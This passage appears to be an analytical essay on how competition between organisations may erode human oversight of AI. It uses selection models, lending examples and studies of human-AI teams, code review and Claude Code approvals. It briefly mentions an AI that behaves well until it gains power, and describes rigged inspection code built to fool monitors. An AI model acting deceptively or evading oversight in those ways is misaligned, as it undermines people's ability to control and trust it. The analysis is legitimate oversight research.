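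Bagg's concessions weaken his argument as a reason to ignore selection. He accepts that efficient farming and advanced weapons spread because the societies that had them grew or won wars. No particular country was bound to colonise the Americas, and a society can refuse to use a technique it considers harmful. But if better weapons and hierarchical states helped to win wars, someone would eventually have adopted them, and others would have had to copy them or face conquest. The length of the transition therefore matters again, because more years give more chances for someone to try.

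He concludes that persuading particular groups to give up a harmful but advantageous practice will not end it, and that people have to change the conditions that make it advantageous. In the case of the two lenders, a charge on automated loans might do a lot, while appealing to the directors' consciences would achieve little.

### Who can bind the competitors

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by asking how people might stop efficient but worthless forms of life from replacing them. He thought it hopeless to prevent such forms from arising, because new combinations of skills would keep producing them and some people would choose to become them. The alternative was to change what success requires, and he preferred to do this with taxes and subsidies rather than an outright ban, so that people could still hand over the tasks where they gained most from doing so.

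Such a scheme could be modest in lending. A loan officer adds $600 to the cost of a loan. A government could charge $300 on each loan that AI decides and pay $300 towards each loan that an officer decides. Both kinds of loan would then cost the same, and if there were equal numbers of each, the charges would cover the payments.

Automated loans would be $300 cheaper in the region next door, which does not have the charge, so borrowers and lenders would have a reason to go there. This is leakage, meaning that activity moves to places or sectors that a rule does not cover. Bostrom argues that any local power that puts other values ahead of productivity faces the same problem on a larger scale. It can control competition inside its borders, but it still has to compete with other powers, and in the long run it will shrink, disappear or drop the policy. A government that expects to fall behind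 may even repeal the charge before it has lost anything. A change that would otherwise take a long time could then happen at once, and the length of the transition would hardly matter.

Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could solve the problem. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that everyone shared and that provided for its own enforcement. Because a singleton would have no outside competitors, it could be less productive than it might be without being outcompeted. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a world dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

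Assadi sets a lower bar than Bostrom for stopping competition from deciding the future. A world government with a monopoly on force could do it, but so could strong multilateral coordination between states, without any authority above them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. On a global scale, governments cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

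Human oversight would be harder to police than fishing, because a fisher can see a boat in the wrong spot, but no one can tell from a signature on a loan whether anyone read the file. Inspection software wouldn't fully solve this, because it can be rigged. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code for a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert readers while helping one side cheat. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

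Assadi's remaining possibility is a defensive advantage strong enough to let a group ignore its competitors and survive. For a long time farmers lacked the ships to reach remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, so foragers there kept their way of life. A lender might be similarly protected if it were a cooperative that lent only its members' savings and never had to attract outside investors. It could keep its loan officers indefinitely, but its share of all lending might still shrink to almost nothing, which Bostrom also counts as a way of losing to competitors.

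### Multiplying the chances of failure

If all three conditions fail, Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could prevent an evolutionary future, one that almost no one would have chosen. For anyone who agrees, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

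The figures below are invented.

| | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 95% | 80% | 90% | 68% |
| Moderate | 80% | 60% | 70% | 34% |
| Optimist | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The result is a lower bound because competition might decide the future even if one of the conditions held. For example, a world government could choose not to interfere. The figures are also conditional on humanity surviving and keeping control of its AI for long enough. If the moderate gives a 20% chance that this fails to happen, the 34% falls to 27%.

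Assadi doesn't recommend any particular probabilities. He argues that nobody can dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future without being very confident about how the world will develop. To bring the bound below 1%, someone would have to be about 79% sure, for each condition in turn, that it won't hold, or at least 99% sure that a particular one won't.

However, the bound holds only if nothing else could prevent the outcome. If there were a 40% chance that something else would prevent it, the moderate's 34% would fall to 20%. Several weak protections might work together, such as national laws, professional rules and customers who prefer to deal with people. The limits on nuclear power that Assadi mentions did not require a world government. Loan officers might also be worth their salaries, so competition would continue without removing them. Assadi also argues that technology might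 change too quickly for any one practice to become dominant.

He could reply that protections like these are temporary. That is a good answer to his question about the very long run, since, as he points out, even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left to life on Earth. It is a weaker answer for a transition of ten or forty years, when temporary protection may be enough. He could also count any successful combination of protections as strong coordination. That would preserve the assumption but make it much harder to say how likely such coordination was.

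The formula has no term for the length of the transition, but length can affect the probabilities that go into it. A longer transition makes states more likely to reach a binding treaty, but it also makes the treaty more likely to collapse before the transition ends. If states have a 2% chance each year of agreeing on a treaty, the chance that they do so is 18% within ten years and 55% within forty. If the treaty then has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving is 74% over ten years and 30% over forty.

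### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on the net cost of human oversight. If loan officers catch enough fraud to cover the $600 they cost, a transition that lasts decades longer does them no harm, and nobody has to restrain the automated lender. If they don't, the outcome depends on how the small yearly losses add up and whether new technology or laws interrupt them before they become large.

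People who expect competition to remove oversight also assume that it punishes inefficiency fairly strictly. If Bagg is right, inefficient practices could survive because many other things affect which firms grow. States may be under even less pressure than firms, since a badly run tax office seldom leads to conquest, but they may be under more if the outcome of a war depends on how fast each side can decide.

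Whether a longer transition protects oversight depends on laws that require oversight. Those laws would have to survive changes of government, lobbying by the firms they restrict, and competition from places without them. Bostrom expects any rule that is only local to give way eventually. The laws would need to last only until the transition ends, but the longer the transition, the longer they would have to withstand these pressures.

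## How selection adds up over time

A simple mathematical model can show how the answer depends on the assumptions. It divides organisations into those that keep human oversight and those that don't, and tracks the first group's share of activity. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. The real difference in growth between the two groups could be much smaller, or could favour oversight.

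### Two kinds of organisation

Suppose overseen organisations as a group grow at a rate *g* each year and the others grow at *g* + *s*. Dividing the size of the first group by the size of the second gives the odds of oversight, which are 9 to 1 when the overseen share, *p*, is 90%. The odds shrink at the rate *s* whatever *g* is, so a boom that lifts every firm equally changes nothing. In terms of the share itself, this becomes:

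dp/dt = −s · p(1 − p)

Biologists and economists call this the replicator equation. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) derives it for a market in which disciplined traders compete with impulsive ones.

The equation is easier to use with logarithms. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by *s* every year, so:

log-odds at the end = log-odds at the start − S

S is cumulative selection, the sum of *s* over all the years. A starting share of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. Selection of 10% a year for thirty years gives an S of 3, which lowers the log-odds to about −0.8, or a share of 31%.

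| Selection strength, *s* | Overseen share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 89% | 88% | 83% |
| 5% a year | 88% | 85% | 67% |
| 10% a year | 85% | 77% | 31% |

In the bottom row, the share of overseen organisations falls by 13 percentage points in the first ten years and by 46 in the next twenty, although the selection pressure stays constant. In line with Fisher's theorem, the yearly loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the overseen share, so it is 0.9 points when the share is 90% and 2.5 points when it is 50%. A regulator who extrapolated linearly from the first decade would expect 51% to remain after thirty years, instead of 31%.

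Selection strength will vary in practice, but the log-odds formula still works because the total change depends only on the sum of the strengths over time. Rescan, Grulois and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment*, tested this on two competing strains of a microscopic alga. They measured each strain's advantage at several fixed levels of salt. A robot then moved more than a hundred populations through randomly changing levels for about 100 generations. The sum of the advantages measured at fixed levels predicted the average change in log-odds well, though individual populations varied more than expected.

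The favoured strain also did worse in changing conditions than in constant conditions with the same average saltiness, because its advantage shrank as saltiness moved away from its preferred level. Lending could work similarly. Suppose automated lenders grow five points faster than overseen ones in each of nine ordinary years, then lose thirty points relative to them in the tenth, during a crisis that their AI handles badly. Cumulative selection over the decade is 0.15. Someone who measured *s* only in an ordinary year would have predicted 0.5.

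### Five years against thirty

The competitive disadvantage of overseeing AI, relative to leaving it alone, probably grows as AI improves. The next table therefore assumes that *s* rises evenly from zero at the start of the transition to 20% a year at its end. It averages 10% a year, so a transition of T years produces cumulative selection of 0.1 × T. The middle column gives the overseen share when each transition ends. The last column gives the share thirty years after the start, assuming *s* stays at 20% once the transition ends.

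| Length of transition | Overseen share when the transition ends | Overseen share at year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 85% | 4% |
| 10 years | 77% | 6% |
| 20 years | 55% | 14% |
| 30 years | 31% | 31% |

The transitions rank in opposite orders in the two columns. A longer transition has more years of competition before it ends, so less oversight remains at that point. But by any fixed date, it has had fewer years at full pressure. At year 30, cumulative selection is 6 − 0.1 × T, so each extra year of transition reduces it by 0.1.

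Whether a longer transition is worse therefore depends on whether selection stops when the transition ends. It might stop because states sign a binding treaty at that point, or because one coalition becomes so dominant that nobody competes with it. It could also stop if advanced AI preserved a society's values indefinitely, as Assadi suggests it might, provided people were still in charge when AI locked those values in. In that case, a society that reached the end of the transition quickly would have more oversight left to preserve.

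There are also good reasons to expect selection to continue. Keeping people involved gives up the most speed and money once AI can make nearly every decision, which is why Growiec and Prettner call it unsustainable in the long run. Selection could fall below 20% a year and still reverse the ranking. If it stays above 10% after the five-year transition, which was its average during that transition, the five-year case has less oversight at year 30 than the thirty-year case.

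If selection never stops, oversight almost disappears in every case, and a longer transition only postpones this. In the thirty-year case, oversight falls to 4% in the middle of year 43, twelve and a half years later than in the five-year case. The delay could matter a great deal to people alive at the time, and it gives them longer to do something about the loss of oversight.

### Counting rounds

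The table assumes that competition runs at the same speed in both cases. But a transition that fits thirty years of AI progress into five might speed up competition too. Suppose the five-year transition has six rounds a year and the thirty-year transition has one, so that each has thirty rounds. If selection per round rises from zero to 20% in each, both end with 31% of activity overseen, and the shorter transition no longer ends with more oversight. Competition would also continue at six rounds a year after the shorter transition. At 20% a round, the overseen share would drop from 31% to 12% in the following year.

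Epidemiologists convert between time and rounds in the same way. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* compared variants of the Covid virus in France by multiplying one variant's growth advantage over another by the average time between infections, which gave the advantage per generation. For organisations, selection per year equals selection per round times the number of rounds in a year.

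More rounds do not always mean more selection, however. If the two lenders closed their accounts every two months instead of every year, they would have six rounds a year, but each would contain only a sixth of the year's profit. The growth gap would fall from five percentage points a round to less than one, and the yearly gap would stay about the same. Lenders also can't find out how good their loans are much faster than borrowers repay them. If the AI is choosing worse customers for three-year loans, its owner may not find out for a year or two, however quickly the AI processes applications.

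AI would speed up selection by making contests more frequent in markets where each contest moves a fixed amount of business. Suppose companies that ship goods ask freight brokers for bids once a year, and each time the automated brokers gain 10% relative to the others. If shippers used AI agents to request bids every two months, and each contest moved as much business as before, selection would rise from 10% to 60% a year. The same could happen in advertising, securities trading or online retail, where customers can switch at once and see the results within days.

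Selection can run much faster among AI systems than among the firms that use them, because researchers can run many generations of AI agents without any firm going out of business. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models played a game of cooperation over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among those based on GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined.

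A product can go through hundreds of revisions while its owner's market share changes slowly. Web browsers, an example that Hendrycks uses, show this. Developers fix bugs in them every week and make larger changes every year. Yet people kept using Internet Explorer long after better browsers had appeared, partly because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. Microsoft retired it only in 2022.

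Hammond and colleagues also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing can adapt. Two hospitals with fixed budgets and fixed districts may constantly compare their costs, but the cheaper one doesn't grow if neither patients nor money can move. Faster comparisons would make the managers more anxious but wouldn't increase selection unless the managers responded by copying each other.

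### The race to pass a rule

So far, nobody in the model does anything about the loss of oversight. Now suppose that at the end of each year there is a 5% chance that a government adopts a permanent rule that brings *s* to zero. The outcome depends on whether the government adopts the rule before the overseen share falls below half.

With one round a year and selection continuing at 20% after the transition, the share falls below half in year 14 of the five-year case and year 26 of the thirty-year case. The government therefore has 13 chances in the first and 25 in the second. The probability that at least one succeeds is 49% (1 − 0.95¹³) in the five-year case and 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵) in the thirty-year case.

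It may be too optimistic to assume that the chance of a rule stays constant. Overseen firms employ people who vote, and the firms have a commercial interest in rules that restrain their rivals, so support for a rule shrinks as these firms do. *Position* (2026) warns that governments that earn most of their revenue from AI will lose their reason to look after citizens, and argues for passing a tax on AI before this happens. The next table compares several ways the chance of a rule might fall.

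| Yearly chance of an effective rule | Rule arrives in time, 5-year transition | Rule arrives in time, 30-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 49% | 72% |
| Starts at 5% and falls in proportion to the overseen share | 43% | 68% |
| Starts at 5% and falls evenly to zero as the share approaches half | 35% | 61% |
| Starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth every year, whatever the share | 32% | 38% |

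The chance of reform is higher in the longer transition in every row. When the chance depends only on the overseen share, it must be higher, because the share is higher in the longer transition at every date. In the last row, however, influence fades with time itself, perhaps because officials get used to AI or because companies build up their lobbying. The additional years then come when reform is already unlikely, so they add only six percentage points to the chance.

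A fast transition could also frighten people into acting. If it raised the yearly chance of a rule to a little over 9%, the five-year case would also reach 72%. A loss of four or five points a year might make the news, but the thirty-year case loses less than a point a year for the first eleven years, and legislators could put that off to deal with more urgent problems.

Faster competition would have the opposite effect. If the five-year transition had six rounds of competition a year while parliament worked at its usual speed, the overseen share would fall below half early in year five. The government would have four chances instead of 13, and a 19% probability of getting a rule in place in time. A longer transition helps most in this case, which requires AI to speed up markets without speeding up lawmaking.

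### When the gap depends on who is left

A fixed *s* assumes that oversight slows a firm's growth by the same amount whether many other firms keep it or few do. Zhang drops the equivalent assumption for traders. Disciplined traders earn money by correcting the mistakes of impulsive ones, so they have fewer opportunities as they become more common. Impulsive traders benefit from the better prices that disciplined traders create. If these effects are strong enough, the market settles at a stable mixture of both kinds. In one of Zhang's examples, disciplined traders end up with 37.5% of the market whatever the starting mixture.

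Loan officers might survive in the same way. When most lenders use AI, the borrowers it misjudges, perhaps people with unusual businesses, become a good market for the few lenders that still interview applicants. If this made the growth gap shrink to zero when the overseen share reached 30%, the share would approach 30% and stay there, and a longer transition would not reduce it further.

Zhang also finds the opposite effect when each kind of trader mainly makes conditions worse for the other. The mixture then becomes a tipping point, above which one kind takes over and below which the other does. Lending would behave like this if officers became cheaper to train when many banks employed them. A short period of heavy losses might then push oversight so low that it could not recover, even if the pressure later eased.

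Zhang also shows that a cost imposed equally on both kinds does not change the final mixture. A licence fee that every lender paid would therefore not help loan officers, but a charge on automated loans alone would. The model is purely theoretical, and Zhang does not test it on trading data.

Other complications could weaken the link between an organisation's costs and its growth. *Replicator dynamics* (2016), a working paper on supply chains, reports that the simple model has little empirical support in markets and shows that an inefficient firm can expand if it is tied to very efficient partners. For example, a lender with expensive loan officers might grow quickly because a large retailer sends it customers. The two-type equation is better for exploring how assumptions interact than for predicting any particular market.

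### Change inside organisations

The two-type model treats each organisation as either overseen or not. In practice, a bank may have people decide large loans and leave small ones to AI, and it can shift the boundary at any time. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, can handle this. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

For oversight, let *z* be the fraction of an organisation's decisions over which people have real power, and z̄ the average across all organisations, weighted by size. Let *w* be an organisation's growth relative to the average. The first term, the covariance, measures selection and is negative if organisations with more oversight grow more slowly. The second term, which includes imitation, is the average change within organisations, weighted by their size at the end of the period.

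Suppose a region has three lenders, and over one year only the third grows, by 10%. The second sees this and lets AI decide more of its loans.

| Lender | Share of all lending, before and after | Its loans decided by a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40%, then 39.2% | 100%, then 100% |
| Second | 40%, then 39.2% | 80%, then 50% |
| Third | 20%, then 21.6% | 0%, then 0% |

People decide 72% of the region's loans at the start of the year and 58.8% at the end. Selection accounts for 1.4 percentage points of this fall. The other 11.8 points come from the second lender's change of policy, which an economist looking only at market shares would miss.

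Imitation is also faster than selection at the beginning. If selection strength is 10% a year, an overseen share of 90% falls to 85% in five years. If instead one in ten overseen organisations drops its oversight each year, the share falls to 53% in the same time. Selection starts slowly because the automated firms are small and have to grow, whereas a board can decide to drop oversight at once.

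*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and AI, includes both gradual and sudden change. In one case, every firm reduces its human share smoothly as AI improves. In the other, firms are either all human or all machine, and the human firms disappear suddenly once AI production becomes cheaper. The model compares markets at different levels of AI capability after firms have adjusted, and doesn't cover how long adjustment takes. If firms adjust quickly, the amount of oversight left depends on how good AI has become, and a longer transition leads to the same outcome later.

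The Price equation does not predict anything by itself. Gardner mentions critics who compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* adds that both of the equation's terms may change in the next generation. If selection accounted for a tenth of the oversight lost last year, it could still account for most of the loss next year, once every board willing to copy had done so.

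For oversight, much of the change in the equation's second term would be deliberate rather than random. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, labels this term "stochastic forces". But a board that dismisses its loan officers after reading a rival's accounts is responding to competition, even though market shares have not changed.

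### Luck among a few competitors

The two-type equation describes a market with so many organisations that good and bad luck cancel out. But many important contests have only a few participants. For example, a country may have four large banks, and the world has a few great powers.

Suppose four lenders start at the same size and two of them keep human oversight. The automated pair has an advantage of 2% a year, but each lender's growth also varies by about 15 percentage points a year for unrelated reasons, such as a bad property deal or a popular advertisement. After five years, the overseen pair has roughly a 38% chance of having gained market share. After thirty years, the chance is about 23%. With 400 lenders instead of four, the chance would be about 0.1% after five years and close to zero after thirty.

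In these figures, luck matters less over time because steady selection adds up faster than random variation. Over thirty years, the effect of selection is six times what it is over five, while the typical effect of luck is only about two and a half times as large. This is another way a long transition can harm oversight, because a weak disadvantage that luck may hide in a short transition has more time to take effect.

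Biologists have a rule of thumb for when selection outweighs chance. To estimate how fast drug-resistant viruses spread in monkeys, *A spatio-temporal assessment of simian/human immunodeficiency virus (SHIV) evolution* assumes that a variant grows steadily once its share of the population passes 1/(N × s), where N is the effective population size and s is the variant's advantage. With 10,000 members and an advantage of 2%, the threshold is 0.5%. With four members and the same advantage, it is more than 100%, so selection never reliably outweighs chance. The rule is only a rough guide here, because large banks can last for a century, while viruses replace themselves in about a day.

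Luck can also have lasting effects. In the two-type equation, the overseen share can approach zero but never reach it. But in a market with only two overseen lenders, a fraud could bankrupt one, and people might blame its directors' caution about AI. If the other then switched to automation, oversight would be gone until somebody chose to bring it back. Equally, an early disaster at an automated lender could discredit automation for a generation, even if automation was cheaper on average.

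### What researchers would have to measure

*Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2016) explains how to separate selection from internal change in real data. Researchers need to survey the same organisations at two dates, recording each organisation's size and the characteristic of interest. Human oversight would be harder to measure than size, because a survey that counted signatures on decisions would miss most of the loss of oversight.

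They also warn that characteristics tend to occur together. Lenders that let AI decide may also be younger than the others, with cheaper funding and better software. In a simple comparison, all of their growth would appear to come from the absence of loan officers. A practice can even help firms grow and still become rarer, because it tends to occur alongside another practice that slows their growth. The remedy is to measure the other characteristics too and estimate the effect of each while holding the rest constant.

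To apply the model to a particular industry, researchers would need at least these quantities:

- The share of decisions over which people have real power at the start. It affects how quickly the first losses become visible.
- The growth gap between organisations with and without oversight, averaged over good years and crises, and how it changes as AI improves. It can come from growth rates directly or from market shares. If the overseen share falls from 90% to 85% in five years, the log-odds formula gives 9% a year. If overseen firms have grown only 2% a year more slowly, most of the fall must have come from firms that changed their practice.
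- How the gap changes as overseen organisations become rare. It may shrink to nothing, or widen.
- The number of rounds in a year, and how much business moves in each.
- How often organisations drop oversight without losing ground first, and how often they restore it.
- The number of competitors and how much their growth varies by chance. Separate markets help to distinguish luck from selection. Gill, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, describe how scientists tracking Covid looked for variants that were growing in several Canadian provinces at once, since one large outbreak was unlikely to explain that.
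- The yearly chance that a government adopts an effective rule, and how that chance responds to the overseen share, to the speed of change and to time.
- The growth gap after the transition ends. Nobody can observe this in advance, and it decides which column of the table comparing the transitions applies.

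## What keeping humans in decisions costs

The growth gap between overseen organisations and their rivals depends on wages, the other costs of human oversight, and its benefits, which can cancel out those costs.

### What a loan officer costs and earns

In the example of the two lenders, the officer's time costs $600 a loan. A loan she takes a week to approve also starts earning interest a week later, and the lender loses applicants who don't want to wait. And she sometimes overrules the AI when it was right.

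But she also catches some of the AI's errors. Her involvement may limit the lender's liability if an applicant sues, and some customers will pay a little more to deal with a person. The amounts below are invented and averaged over all loans.

| Item | Assumption | Effect on profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Ten hours of an officer's time | −$600 |
| Delay | One week's interest margin | −$20 |
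| Lost volume | One good applicant in 20 leaves, each worth $1,000 | −$50 |
| Worse decisions | In 1 file in 100, she approves a bad loan that the AI would have refused, losing $8,000 | −$80 |
| Errors caught | In 4 files in 100, she stops a bad loan that the AI would have approved, saving $8,000 | +$320 |
| Liability | Fewer lawsuits and fines | +$30 |
| Trust | Customers accept a slightly higher rate | +$100 |
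| Net effect | | −$300 |

The net cost of oversight here is half the wages. If the officer stopped eight bad loans in a hundred instead of four, she would earn the lender $20 more than she cost, and selection would favour keeping her. If the AI improved until she had no bad loans left to stop, the net cost would rise to $620, the most it could reach unless one of the other items changed.

Lost volume is the cost most likely to change, because it has no obvious limit. Growiec and Prettner expect slow human decisions to hold back a fully automated economy. They think such an economy could otherwise grow about as fast as its stock of computing hardware, or 20–30% a year. Wages would be trivial compared with that lost growth. A milder version of the problem could arise wherever AI produces work faster than people can check it.

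The benefits also differ in how much actual review they require. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that reviewers can stay formally responsible for decisions even as it becomes hard to tell who made them. A $2 signature catches almost no errors, but the officer's name on the letter may still reassure customers and lawyers, which is worth up to $130 in the table. A lender with nominal oversight would then be more profitable than one with real oversight or none, at least until a court or journalist examined how it made decisions.

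### People alone, AI alone, and both together

Experiments can test whether human reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a loan officer does.

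The analysis expressed its 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis found both patterns, using the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro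 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

If lending works the same way, the officer's review improves decisions while she is better than the AI, and starts to make them worse at some point after the AI overtakes her. That point would come near the start of the transition. From then on, keeping her would put the lender at a disadvantage even if she worked for free.

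The loss may not be inevitable. The analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most of the research had overlooked ways to help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions had turned out. Results were tentatively better in studies that gave this feedback. When the AI explained its advice, people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone if they also got feedback, and to fall short if they didn't. A loan officer may have to wait three years for feedback on a decision.

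The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, with little human involvement. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people or AI working alone (*g* = −0.35).

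This shortfall is larger than the one in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The authors checked only small samples of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems were probably out of date. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

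Medical trials have had similar results. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians who could use it gained very little of that advantage.

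Newer systems may be easier to work with. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, found that physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 62% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The AI helped the physicians, but showing that they also improved on its diagnoses would require comparing their results with those of the AI alone.

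Data from real clinics are harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of such systems, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The clinicians saw the list before choosing, so their agreement could mean that the AI was right or that they deferred to it.

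All these studies measure average performance on fairly ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about an error that happens once in twenty years, or about an AI that behaves well until it has more power. These risks are among the main reasons people give for wanting oversight, but they hardly affect a firm's profits in a normal year.

### What happened in chess

People could once improve a chess program's play, but they no longer can. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards a person working with a program could still do better than a program alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, largely because they were good at choosing which program to consult and which positions it should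 examine more deeply.

Chess programs have since improved so much that human corrections rarely help. The best programs are rated several hundred points above any person. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2% of the available points. When someone that much weaker overrules the program, they will nearly always replace a good move with a worse one. People remained useful partners to the programs for perhaps ten to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

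But chess is unusually easy to automate. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can play millions of practice games and learn each result immediately. A loan officer might know that the town's largest employer is about to close, which the AI's data don't yet show. Her contribution could therefore last longer than a chess player's, although it would shrink if the AI got the same information.

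People can disagree about what a bank or a tax office should be trying to do, whereas nobody needs to check whether a chess program is trying to win. A loan officer who is worse than the AI at predicting defaults can still object that the lender treats some applicants unfairly. Better predictions don't remove this reason for oversight, but acting on the officer's objection may earn the lender nothing.

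### When AI writes faster than people can review

Software development offers an example of lost volume. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

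| | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Its developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. If reviewers had kept their old workload and standards, output could have grown by only about half. The company would have given up roughly half of the pull requests it eventually produced, unless it had moved more people into reviewing.

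The figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, until it roughly equalled the company's entire earlier output. The share of code that people checked therefore fell even though they did more reviews, so whether human oversight increased depends on which of the two is measured.

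The reduced review did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that developers merged had fallen from 91% to 85% by the end, and the share that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. The reviews the company gave up may have been catching few serious errors, in which case they weren't worth doing. But developers only revert a change when they notice that something is wrong. According to He and colleagues, their measures can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain, so the results are evidence only against a sudden drop in quality.

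Where people did review code, pull requests that the company had labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. Some of the added output had causes other than AI, and the study's more cautious estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so most firms would probably have seen a smaller increase and less pressure on reviewers.

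### How often people let agents act alone

AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, and their users can often choose how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

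The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and this kind of supervision takes less time. But people seem to check less as the work gets harder. Among the agent actions that Anthropic examined across its customers' own software, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest but only 67% of the most complex.

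Individual approvals seem to have protected users very little. Users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

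Testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%. That is a small gain for the time spent if each approval takes a few seconds and a developer gives dozens or hundreds a day. Anthropic reports that teams using the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that chose to adopt it may already have differed from the rest.

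Anthropic sells the product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. Users were also much less passive about larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Asking people fewer but more important questions could make oversight more effective and less time-consuming. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

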